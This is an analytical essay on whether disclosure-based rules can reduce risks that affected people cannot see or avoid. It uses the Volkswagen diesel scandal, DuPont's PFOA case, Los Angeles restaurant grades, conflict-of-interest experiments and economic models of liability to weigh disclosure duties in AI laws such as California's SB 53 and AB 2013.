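# Can disclosure rules govern AI risks that people cannot see or avoid?

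## Disclosure rules and the risks they are asked to govern

A disclosure-based rule governs what a firm must say, or may not falsely say, but does not otherwise restrict its conduct. Rules of this kind require nutrition labels, company accounts and restaurant hygiene grades, and they make up much of the new law on advanced artificial intelligence. Lawmakers mostly write them for people who will read the information and choose a better product. Some products, however, injure people who never chose them and cannot perceive the danger, and it is much less clear how disclosure helps those people.

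Volkswagen's "clean diesel" cars did harm of this sort. The company began selling them in the United States in 2008 and advertised them to environmentally conscious drivers. Software in each car detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during the tests. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the lawful level, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Alexander and Schwandt (2022), in *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, tracked the spread of the cars across the country and found that one extra cheating car per 1,000 cars raised the rate of low birth weight by 1.9 percent and infant mortality by 1.7 percent. In the working-paper version, Alexander and Schwandt (2019) also found that gasoline versions of the same models, which similar people bought, had no effect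 on births, so the kind of county where the diesels sold well is unlikely to explain the result. They estimated that the 607,781 cheating cars sold by 2015, some of them Fiat Chrysler models, led to 38,611 additional babies of low birth weight.

Many of the mothers had presumably never owned one of these cars, and nobody on the street could have told a cheating diesel's exhaust from any other car's. Harm to people who neither made nor bought a product is called third-party harm, or an "externality" in economics.

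The FTC sued over the advertising in March 2016. Volkswagen and its subsidiary Porsche repaid car buyers more than $9.5 billion, which the FTC described as "sufficient to compensate consumers fully". The money went to people who had heard the false claim and paid for the car, so the babies, who were not consumers, received none of it. The suit still helped them somewhat, because more than 86 percent of the owners who completed a claim handed the car back, and the alternative was a modification to meet clean-air rules. The Department of Justice and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) obtained relief for the environment through separate court orders.

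### Rules about speech and rules about conduct

Disclosure-based rules take three forms. The most familiar is a duty to tell buyers or the public something specific. Los Angeles County, for example, makes restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. The second is a duty to report to an authority. Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires a chemical manufacturer to inform the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance poses a substantial risk of injury. Both are mandated disclosure, a legal duty to provide specified information. The third form, a ban on false claims, applies mainly once a firm has chosen to make a claim. The FTC used this rule against Volkswagen.

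Disclosure rules include more than researchers on the subject usually study. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) study only what they call transparency systems, which are government mandates that make organisations give the public factual information in comparable form and at regular intervals. Their definition excludes warnings such as "keep out of the reach of children", because warnings give an expert's conclusion without the facts behind it.

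A conduct rule, by contrast, requires, limits or forbids what a firm does or what its product can do. One example is an emission limit for cars. According to Fung and colleagues, a standard specifies whether and when a firm must change its practices, and sometimes how, whereas a transparency system specifies none of this and relies on how people react to the information, which is hard to predict. Approval before sale is a stricter kind of conduct rule, under which a firm may not sell a product until an authority has accepted evidence about it. Liability applies after an injury, when a court makes whoever caused it pay.

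In practice, regulation mixes disclosure rules with limits on conduct. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compare disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as ways to regulate AI and conclude that the textbook categories are malleable. The Volkswagen diesel case supports that conclusion. US law limited what the cars could emit and required the manufacturer to certify to the EPA that they would meet the limit. Volkswagen's software defeated both requirements by falsifying the evidence. Alexander and Schwandt accordingly blame the scandal on weak enforcement rather than lax rules. A limit on conduct is only as good as the authority's information about that conduct, so the case does not simply favor limits over disclosure. But if Volkswagen had told the truth, the limit would have kept its cars off the market whether or not any buyer minded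 the pollution.

### Hidden risks and inescapable ones

A risk can be imperceptible or unavoidable without being both, though people often speak as if the two were the same. It is imperceptible if the person exposed cannot detect it unaided, and unavoidable if that person could not escape it with reasonable effort or expense even after being told of it. US consumer law has a related test of whether people could "reasonably avoid" an injury.

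Psychologists have long measured people's knowledge of a risk separately from their control over it. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated a well-known 1978 study in which participants rated 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. The questions included how precisely the people exposed to a risk know it, and how far a person could avoid death or serious injury through skill or diligence. The ratings still fell into two broad groups, labeled dread and uncertainty. In the earlier studies reviewed in the paper, lack of control was associated with dread, and unobservable effects with the unknown. These findings concern how people perceive risks, which may differ from their actual exposure, but they suggest that the distinction is not only a legal one.

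Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of risk.

| | People could escape it at reasonable cost if they knew | People could not escape it at reasonable cost |
|---|---|---|
| **People can perceive it** | A hot stove | Smoke in a shared workplace |
| **People cannot perceive it** | An undeclared allergen in packaged food | Contaminated groundwater, where homes have no other supply |

Disclosure is best suited to risks that people cannot see but can avoid once they know about them. An allergen label, for example, lets a person with the allergy choose a different food. A label on a hot stove adds little because the danger is already obvious. Workers in a smoky office also know about the risk, but they would still have to breathe the smoke if a notice were posted.

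Disclosure can make people aware of a hidden risk, but it cannot give them a way to avoid it. Fung and colleagues found this limit in American workplaces, where the law requires employers to label hazardous substances. The labels had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change conditions in the jobs they had.

Which column a risk belongs in depends on a person's alternatives as much as on the hazard. In Bangladesh, where arsenic contaminates much of the groundwater, researchers went door to door and told households the arsenic level in their own well. The resulting study, *Can information alone change behavior?*, found that learning that a well was unsafe raised the probability of changing to another within a year by 0.37. Defenders of disclosure can fairly claim this large response, but it was possible because another well existed. The households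 that changed wells spent fifteen times as long getting water, and how much extra time still counts as "reasonable cost" is a matter of judgement.

Residents near the Washington Works, a DuPont chemical plant outside Parkersburg, West Virginia, did not even get the information. DuPont used a compound called PFOA there in connection with its Teflon products. According to EPA (2013), a memorandum on the later settlement, company documents indicated that DuPont understood in 1987 that tap water in nearby homes exceeded its own community exposure guideline of one part per billion, and that it confirmed this in 1988 and 1991. The EPA alleged that DuPont should have reported the results under section 8(e) and did not. The agency received them in 2001 from a lawyer who had obtained the documents while suing the company.

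EPA (2005) announced a penalty of $10.25 million for this and seven other alleged violations, then the largest civil administrative penalty in the agency's history. The statutory maximum for a single count, over human data that DuPont had held since 1981, was nearly $184 million, but the EPA doubted that it could win that much in litigation.

A prompt report would have revealed the contamination, but it would not by itself have brought anyone clean water. The residents' situation changed because of orders about the water supply. As amended by the EPA in 2017, the orders required treatment or alternate water for any drinking water supply in the sampling area with more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA. (DuPont's guideline of one part per billion is about fourteen times higher.) The orders drew partly on information that the agency had gathered through the settlement, so disclosure did help,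 years late, by giving an authority grounds to use a power it already had. This is the most plausible way for a duty to disclose to protect people who cannot protect themselves, and it requires an authority that has such a power and is willing to use it.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Buyers can find a risk almost as hard to perceive as bystanders do. Economists sort goods by when a buyer learns their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give petrol as an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows, and clothes as a search good, which a shopper inspects before paying. Wine is an experience good, which the buyer judges by drinking it. The economist Phillip Nelson proposed this classification in 1970, and Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even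 after use. Repairs are the usual example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that a customer who has paid the mechanic still has to worry that the work was unnecessary or was never done.

The distinction matters because buyers can punish a bad seller only if they can judge what they bought. A merchant who sells bad wine loses the customer, even without a regulator. Buyers can't judge a credence good even after using it, so a dishonest seller can keep a good reputation for years. Low emissions were a credence quality of the Volkswagen diesels. Owners drove the cars every day without noticing the excess emissions, and the model range twice won a "Green Car of the Year" award. Information from outside the transaction can correct this problem, which is a good argument for mandated disclosure and for policing false claims. But that information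 helps the buyer, while a person downwind of the car is not party to the sale and has no purchase to withhold.

### Six conditions for disclosure to reduce harm

Fung and colleagues (2004) describe disclosure as a cycle in which a law brings out new information, users take it in and act on it, and the firm notices and responds. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) later argued in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, based on eight American policies, that the cycle works only when the information becomes part of the everyday routines of users and firms. The 2004 account assumes that the information is accurate. Nobody can assume that about hidden hazards, so the chain of conditions has to start earlier, with what the firm itself knows. It also has to include the reader's motive to act, because the person who reads about a risk may not be the person who bears it. For disclosure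 to reduce harm, six conditions must hold.

1. The firm knows the risk. It may never have looked, or the harm may happen where few people are present to notice, as with many medical errors in hospitals.
2. The firm reports the risk truthfully. It may keep the results to itself, as the EPA alleged that DuPont did.
3. Someone takes the report in. The intended readers may ignore it, as most patients do with published report cards on hospitals.
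4. That person cares about the harm. A driver may learn that an engine pollutes and buy the car anyway, since other people will breathe most of the exhaust.
5. That person can act on it. A worker may read the hazard label and have no other job to go to.
6. The firm responds by lowering the risk. It may do something cheaper, such as replacing a chemical on the reporting list with one that is off the list and perhaps more toxic.

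Restaurant grades in Los Angeles meet all six conditions, which helps explain why they are the favourite example among defenders of disclosure. County inspectors find the problems, so the first two conditions do not depend on restaurants being honest. The grade hangs in the window, where diners see it as they decide where to eat. Diners care about hygiene because they are about to eat the food, and they can usually go elsewhere. Owners, in turn, monitor their revenue. Fung and colleagues report that early research found that C-graded restaurants lost revenue, hygiene improved across the county, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell.

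Few hazards meet all six conditions. Disclosure needs every one of them to hold, so modest doubts about each add up quickly. If each condition held four times in five, given the ones before it, all six would hold about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). These numbers are only an illustration, and they may understate disclosure's chances. One report can reach customers, neighbours, investors and officials at the same time, and a single reader with enough leverage may be enough. Conditions three to five therefore have several chances to hold. The first two don't, because the firm's report can't tell any of these readers about a risk that the firm has not found or has hidden.

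The same chain applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Statutes define them by the computing power used to train a model and often by revenue too. A safety framework is a developer's own published account of how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does to limit them. If an attacker uses a model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital may have had no dealings with the company that trained the model, and its patients are even less likely to have had any. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* criticises SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, because it requires developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk but does not define an adequate assessment or forbid the release of a model that fails one.

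## Whether people read and use what firms must tell them

A firm may know a risk and report it truthfully, but the report achieves nothing if nobody reads and understands it. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argued that this is what usually happens. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred that require one party to inform another, and surveyed the research on whether such requirements work. They concluded that most do not, and in a 2014 book they recommended abandoning mandated disclosure.

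Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to standard information that lawmakers choose in advance and require a specialist, such as a lender or a surgeon, to give to someone facing an unfamiliar decision. They do not deny that information can help people decide. But for this kind to help, lawmakers must pick the right facts, the specialist must convey them, and the person must read, understand and use them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think so many steps rarely all succeed, however well the form is written.

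### Why lawmakers like disclosure and keep adding to it

Part of their explanation is political. A law often starts when a single misfortune, such as a family losing its house, puts pressure on lawmakers to prevent another. Requiring disclosure lets them respond at almost no cost to the treasury. It appeals to believers in free markets because it doesn't restrict prices or products, and it leaves the choice to the individual. Firms seldom resist it strongly, because the alternative may be stricter. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state the cost of credit, by 92 votes to none. If a disclosure fails, its supporters can always conclude that the form needs to be improved.

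Disclosures also multiply, since lawmakers can always imagine a borrower or patient whom one more fact would have helped. In a summary of *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) compares the public's attention to a common pasture. Each new disclosure duty uses a little of it and leaves less for the others, but lawmakers think only about the problem in front of them. His example is the US mortgage. After the financial crisis, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a simpler loan form, which did well in the bureau's own tests. But at a real closing, it is one of at least 50 forms the borrower receives, easily more than 100 pages in all, and no single agency has the power to reduce the total.

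This makes disclosure hard to fix through better design. A form can work in a laboratory test, where readers give it their full attention, and still fail when people have a real decision to make.

### Skipping, misreading and forgetting

Most people do not want to make every decision that disclosure offers them. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, collects some of the book's evidence. In one study, half of patients wanted their doctor to choose the treatment. In another, employees typically spent less than an hour deciding how to invest their retirement savings. Richard Posner, a prominent US judge, admitted that he signed his home loan papers without reading them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider consider this sensible, because reading every disclosure would leave little time for anything else.

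For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the software licence, the terms a buyer accepts before using a program, and most of those who did read no more than a small portion.

Low readership would not matter much if a few careful readers could protect everyone else. Economists call this idea the informed-minority hypothesis. A seller who can't tell readers from non-readers has to offer both the same terms, so if enough readers refuse bad terms, everyone gets good ones. In a well-known numerical example, a third of buyers are informed. In the working-paper version of their study, which had a smaller sample, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) found that at most 0.2 percent of shoppers kept a licence open for even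 one second. They estimated that a seller would do better to lose all of these readers than to offer maintenance and support, a single buyer-friendly term. That would probably hold even if readers were ten times as common.

Bakos and colleagues drew cautious conclusions because sellers may still behave well to protect their reputations. Shoppers also opened licences somewhat more often when the company was small or the product was free, so they seem to have had a rough idea of when to be suspicious.

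A licence is also an imperfect test of mandated disclosure, because the seller writes it. An essay on the book in The Regulatory Review argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider confuse fine print that companies write to protect themselves with facts that governments make them reveal. Radin (2014), in *Dismissing Disclosure?*, adds that many mandates exist because firms abused their freedom to write the fine print. People who do not read would be just as exposed without the mandates. This is a good reason not to repeal disclosure laws without replacing them, but it does not show that they work.

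Medical studies are harder to dismiss because patients have strong reasons to pay attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe one in which researchers tried to teach patients how health insurers paid their doctors. The researchers mailed the information, tested patients and repeated it by telephone, and set simple quizzes. Patients learned a good deal, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions. In a large study of women with breast cancer, fewer than half understood survival rates and fewer than a fifth understood recurrence rates, although the women considered both important and had consulted many sources.

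Nutrition labels are the main exception that Ben-Shahar and Schneider allow. Sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell after their makers had to list the fat content on the label. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider have doubts even about this case, because tastes were already changing and shoppers who cut down on one fatty food tended to eat more of another.

### Advisers who disclose and then give worse advice

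Disclosure can also change how the person disclosing behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers who stood to gain from a client's bad decision. Those who disclosed this conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who did not.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full design. The 147 participants were students who served as either advisers or estimators. Estimators saw a jar of coins from about three feet away for about ten seconds, guessed its value, and earned more the closer they came. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. One group of advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. The other group earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and in about half of these cases the estimator received a printed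 note disclosing this. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per round | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
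| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4, but estimators discounted that advice by only about $2.50 more. With disclosure, individual guesses were more widely scattered and missed by more, even though their average of $18.14 was almost exactly right.

The differences in earnings between the disclosed and undisclosed groups were only marginally significant. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers were fairly accurate at this task, and those who had to disclose wrote the warning out by hand. On average, advisers suggested about $204,000 when they gained from accuracy, $236,137 when they had a hidden conflict and $255,394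 when they disclosed it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

Two explanations seem plausible. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the client to discount their advice. They may also feel free to mislead someone who has had fair warning, which psychologists call moral licensing. The follow-up studies supported licensing more, since participants judged misleading a client to be less unethical after a disclosure. The evidence on exaggeration was more mixed, because a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice.

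Clients can also feel obliged to follow advice that they distrust. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, participants chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth on average more than twice as much as the other. When an adviser with a hidden conflict of interest recommended the worse roll, 52 percent of participants took it, compared with 81 percent when the adviser disclosed the conflict. After the disclosure, participants trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser and found it more awkward to refuse. They resisted better if they decided in private or had time to think. They also resisted better if they learned of the conflict from an outside source, which suggests that who delivers a warning can matter as much as its wording.

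Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review other experiments, in which disclosure reduced bias because clients received feedback, clients could punish bad advisers, or the setting reminded advisers of a duty to put clients first. They argue that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot, since many advisers gave figures outside a range they knew to be correct. A doctor with ties to a drug company, by contrast, usually believes in the drug. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the point is fair. It applies even more to hidden hazards, where years may pass before anyone can compare a firm's statements with the facts. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, later ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They too concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse,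 though they think it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

### Firms that improve although few people read

The most useful reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider accepts that few people read disclosures but argues that disclosure can still change what firms do. Another essay in The Regulatory Review, by a researcher on mandated disclosure, argues that firms may improve because they must measure a problem or because they fear looking bad. When Congress required ratings of how easily cars roll over, manufacturers measured the risk, refined the measurements and adopted industry standards to reduce it. After the federal Medicare program published ratings of kidney dialysis centers, death rates fell at centers with poor ratings, although the ratings did not change the number of patients overall. Loewenstein and colleagues are sceptical of disclosure, but they accept that when health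 and safety disclosures work, they tend to do so by changing the behavior of the firms that make them.

Drinking water is the most relevant of these cases, because households can do little to change their supplier. A rule that made utilities report contaminants to their customers led large utilities to reduce their total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent. So disclosure can help people who have no practical way to avoid a risk. But these utilities already faced legal limits, and the reports made them comply better. The case is good evidence for adding disclosure to limits on conduct, but it doesn't show what the reports would have achieved without those limits.

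Firms can also respond by improving the reported figure instead of the product. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of hospital report cards, which found that providers became reluctant to treat the most severely ill patients because their deaths would hurt the ratings. Costs rose and outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. A firm that plainly cares about the report can therefore still fail the sixth condition, that it responds by lowering the risk.

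Bubb accepts the book's case against disclosures that try to equip people for a careful decision, but thinks it neglects those that aim to influence a quick choice. He would test each disclosure and keep those that work, with no general presumption for or against the method. A letter grade in a restaurant window is about as quick and simple as disclosure gets, which is why so much of the argument has been about Los Angeles's restaurant grades.

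### What restaurant grades achieved

The claim that the Los Angeles grades meet all six conditions rests largely on *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, a 2003 study by the economists Jin and Leslie. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county voted a month later to make restaurants display their inspection grades, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Jin and Leslie combined the county's inspection records with confidential sales-tax data and hospital admissions for 1996 to 1998.

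"The Effect of Information on Product Quality" found that posting hygiene grades in Los Angeles County restaurants raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before grades were posted, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in 5 percent more revenue than a B. The paper also found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 percent relative to the rest of California and to other digestive disorders. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent at the start of the program to 83 percent by 2003.

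The hospital finding had a large influence on policy. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61 percent of the debates identified by *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). The same paper found that the result does not hold when the data cover a longer period.

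They extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had peaked in Southern California in 1994, so admissions in Los Angeles were already falling steeply when the grades were introduced. As a check, they applied the original method to neighboring counties that had not changed their grading rules and found the same "effect" there. The original model had also assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one fell and the other rose. When they dropped this assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect of the grades disappeared.

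Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in the same journal. They showed that hospital admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, though not significantly relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this unlikely. Inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually, yet the drop was immediate and equally large across ten counties. They traced the outbreak mainly to one egg ranch. California responded with conduct rules, namely compulsory salmonella testing, vaccination and stricter safety protocols.

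The critics have the stronger argument, and the 20 percent figure should no longer count as evidence for disclosure. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out the possibility that scores rose because inspectors became more lenient. It is still clear that diners responded to the grades and that restaurants wanted an A, but without those data it is less clear that the food became safer.

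Later evidence from New York City gives some support for restaurant grades. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reported a study by Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg, who found that salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after the city introduced grades, compared with the five years before. However, people were misled about Los Angeles by the same kind of evidence, a comparison of one place with its surroundings before and after a change.

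### Labels and summaries for AI

Some proposals for AI would disclose the source of a message, for example by labeling text that an AI system wrote. Cain's dissertation describes an experiment with Moore that is relevant to such labels, although it did not involve AI. They asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Their answers still shifted toward the figure, and the warnings had no significant effect. An AI label is a weaker warning, since readers do not learn from it whether anyone wants to mislead them or in which direction. It may satisfy readers who want to know the source without making the message any less persuasive.

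California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of the data they use to train their models, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement. Supporters often compare these summaries to nutrition labels. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the summaries do not contain what their intended users need. A summary can reveal that a dataset includes personal information, but someone who wants to know whether it includes a particular document needs something else, such as a way to submit the document and get a yes or no.

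Outsiders also have few ways to check a summary. A model can memorize a text without ever reproducing it, and questioning a model will not reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. A shorter or clearer summary would not solve either problem. Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry mostly about readers who lack the time or skill to use a disclosure, but Shen and colleagues describe one that even a diligent expert could not verify.

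### People who had a choice

Nearly everyone in these studies was making their own decision. Software buyers could refuse the licence, estimators could ignore the adviser, and diners could avoid a restaurant graded C. They stood to lose by not reading the disclosure or by misusing it, yet many did one or the other. Disclosure is less likely to help bystanders, such as patients when an attacker steals their hospital records, because they have no comparable decision to make.

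## Why informed buyers do not protect outsiders

Suppose disclosure works perfectly. The firm knows exactly how dangerous its product is and says so, and every customer reads and understands the report. Customers will then use the report to protect themselves. Whether they also protect anyone else depends on the fourth condition, that the person who takes in the information cares about the harm.

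Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give the example of a pizza parlour, which loses business if its pizzas give customers food poisoning but probably keeps its customers if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. They doubt that lawsuits by customers do much good for widely sold products, because the fear of losing sales already pushes firms to make those products safer. They think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are "strangers" to the firm, since the firm does not expect to lose sales by injuring them.

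### A safeguard that customers will not pay for

Suppose a firm can buy a safeguard for $40 million that would reduce expected harm (the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability) by $8 million for customers and $80 million for outsiders. Fully informed customers would pay at most $8 million more for the safer product. The firm would therefore lose at least $32 million on the safeguard, so it declines to buy it. Buying it would have prevented $88 million of expected harm for $40 million, a net gain to society of $48 million.

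Everyone in this example is informed and honest. If the whole $88 million of harm had fallen on customers, they would have paid for the safeguard, and disclosure would have worked as its defenders expect.

Now suppose that some of the outsiders' harm comes back to the firm as a cost, because victims sue, a regulator fines it, investors sell their shares or its reputation suffers. Call the fraction that comes back the returned share, s. In millions of dollars, the safeguard now saves the firm 80s, in addition to the 8 it can collect from customers. The firm buys the safeguard only if

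8 + 80s > 40, which means s > 0.4.

Disclosure can help outsiders only by raising s enough to change what the firm does, for example by giving victims the evidence they need for a lawsuit. If a new reporting law doubles s from 0.15 to 0.3, the firm's benefit from the safeguard rises from $20 million to $32 million, but the firm still declines to adopt it. A smaller increase, from 0.35 to 0.45, would lead the firm to adopt it. Real firms can usually choose among several safeguards, so a modest rise in s may still persuade them to adopt the cheaper ones.

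A low returned share also makes the product too cheap. Polinsky and Shavell point out that customers ignore the injuries their purchases cause to strangers, so they buy too many pizzas from the parlour with the dangerous vans. If the parlour had to pay for those injuries, it would charge more, and even customers who never thought about pedestrians would buy fewer.

### Losses larger than the firm

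A firm cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000. That person will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility could lose only its $100 million.

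This puts a ceiling on s. Suppose the $80 million of expected harm to outsiders is a one-in-100 chance of an accident that costs them $8 billion, and the safeguard would prevent it. A firm worth $2 billion can lose at most $2 billion of that, so s cannot exceed 0.25. Even if the victims were certain to sue and win, the safeguard would be worth only $28 million to the firm (8 + 80 × 0.25), and the firm would not adopt it. The firm would have to be worth more than $3.2 billion for the threat of liability to change that decision.

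Fines do not remove the ceiling, because a firm that can't pay its victims can't pay a regulator either. Pommey (2026) analyses the case where penalties exceed the wealth of the people who should have prevented the accident. Investors do not remove the ceiling either, since shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Disclosure may help victims discover who harmed them and win in court, but it does not give the firm more money to pay them.

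Che and Spier, in a paper on firms that arrange their finances to avoid paying damages, cite a 41 percent rise in taxi and livery-car accidents in New York City in the 1990s. Many of the victims, often bystanders on the sidewalk, won damages in court but could not collect them.

Insurance could cover harm that a firm's own assets cannot pay for, but firms with few assets have little reason to buy it. Shavell calculates that if the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. The law can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that both can improve firms' decisions but may also keep out some small firms whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe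 how careful they are, but it makes them less careful if insurers cannot.

### Why silence about outsiders costs nothing

Some economists have argued that buyers can learn the quality of firms' products even without a disclosure law. In this argument, known as unravelling, the firm with the best product discloses its quality because buyers would otherwise assume it was average. The average quality of the silent firms then falls, so the best of them discloses too, and so on until only the worst has a reason to stay silent. Buyers can therefore take silence as a sign of poor quality.

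Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that this works even when there is only one seller. His example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may not lie about it, but may be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the exact number.

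Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman leaves out is very unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than to reveal everything.

Both results need strong assumptions. The seller must know the quality and make only true statements, and disclosing and checking those statements must cost almost nothing. Buyers must also correctly interpret a seller's silence. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes verification to an extreme, because the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts, in which case the salesman can report the most favourable ones. Grossman concludes that a disclosure law is unnecessary when disclosure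 is free, but he warns that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly and tells readers to view the policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory under conditions that should have favoured it. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or stayed silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. In theory, every sender who sees a 2 or higher should report it, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

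The 324 participants followed the theory only when their numbers were high. Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90 percent of the time, but a 2 only 44.5 percent of the time. Hiding a 2 was profitable because receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average when the sender stayed silent. Receivers underestimated how often senders with a 2 or a 3 would report it, so they overestimated the chance that a silent sender had one of those numbers. Even some participants who played shrewdly as senders were naive as receivers.

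Participants' behavior eventually matched the theory in the sessions where they learned the true number after every round. Showing them overall statistics late in the session was not enough. The published version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), therefore limits the finding of too little scepticism to cases without repeated feedback. Apple buyers get such feedback when they open the box, but people exposed to a slow-acting chemical may wait decades for it and may never learn which product was responsible.

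Jin and colleagues also list failures of voluntary disclosure outside the laboratory. Most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it, and business schools with poor rankings are less likely to display them. Some theorists have suggested that a firm may avoid testing its product so that nobody can ask for the results. If so, pressure to disclose could undermine the first condition, that the firm knows the risk.

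Unravelling has a more basic limitation for outsiders, which would remain even if every buyer reasoned perfectly. Grossman ranks qualities by how much buyers will pay for them, so his model treats two products as equivalent to buyers if they would pay the same for both. Two cars that differ only in what their exhaust does to other people are equivalent in this sense, unless drivers care about those people. The maker of the dirtier car can stay silent, and buyers who correctly infer the worst will still pay just as much for it. Unravelling gives no reason to expect firms to reveal harms that fall only on outsiders.

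### Warnings for smokers and smoke-free laws

Tobacco is a hard test for disclosure because one purchase can injure both the buyer and the people nearby. Cigarette packs in the United States have carried a health warning since 1966, initially that smoking might be hazardous to "your health". A smoker could respond by quitting, but a waiter in a smoky restaurant could not put out the customers' cigarettes. *Association of Indoor Smoke-Free Air Laws with Hospital Admissions* attributes 38,000 deaths a year among American nonsmokers to heart disease and lung cancer associated with secondhand smoke. *Impact of Total Indoor Smoking Ban on Cardiovascular Disease Hospitalizations and Mortality* puts the worldwide figure at about 1.2 million deaths a year, roughly 15 percent of all deaths from tobacco.

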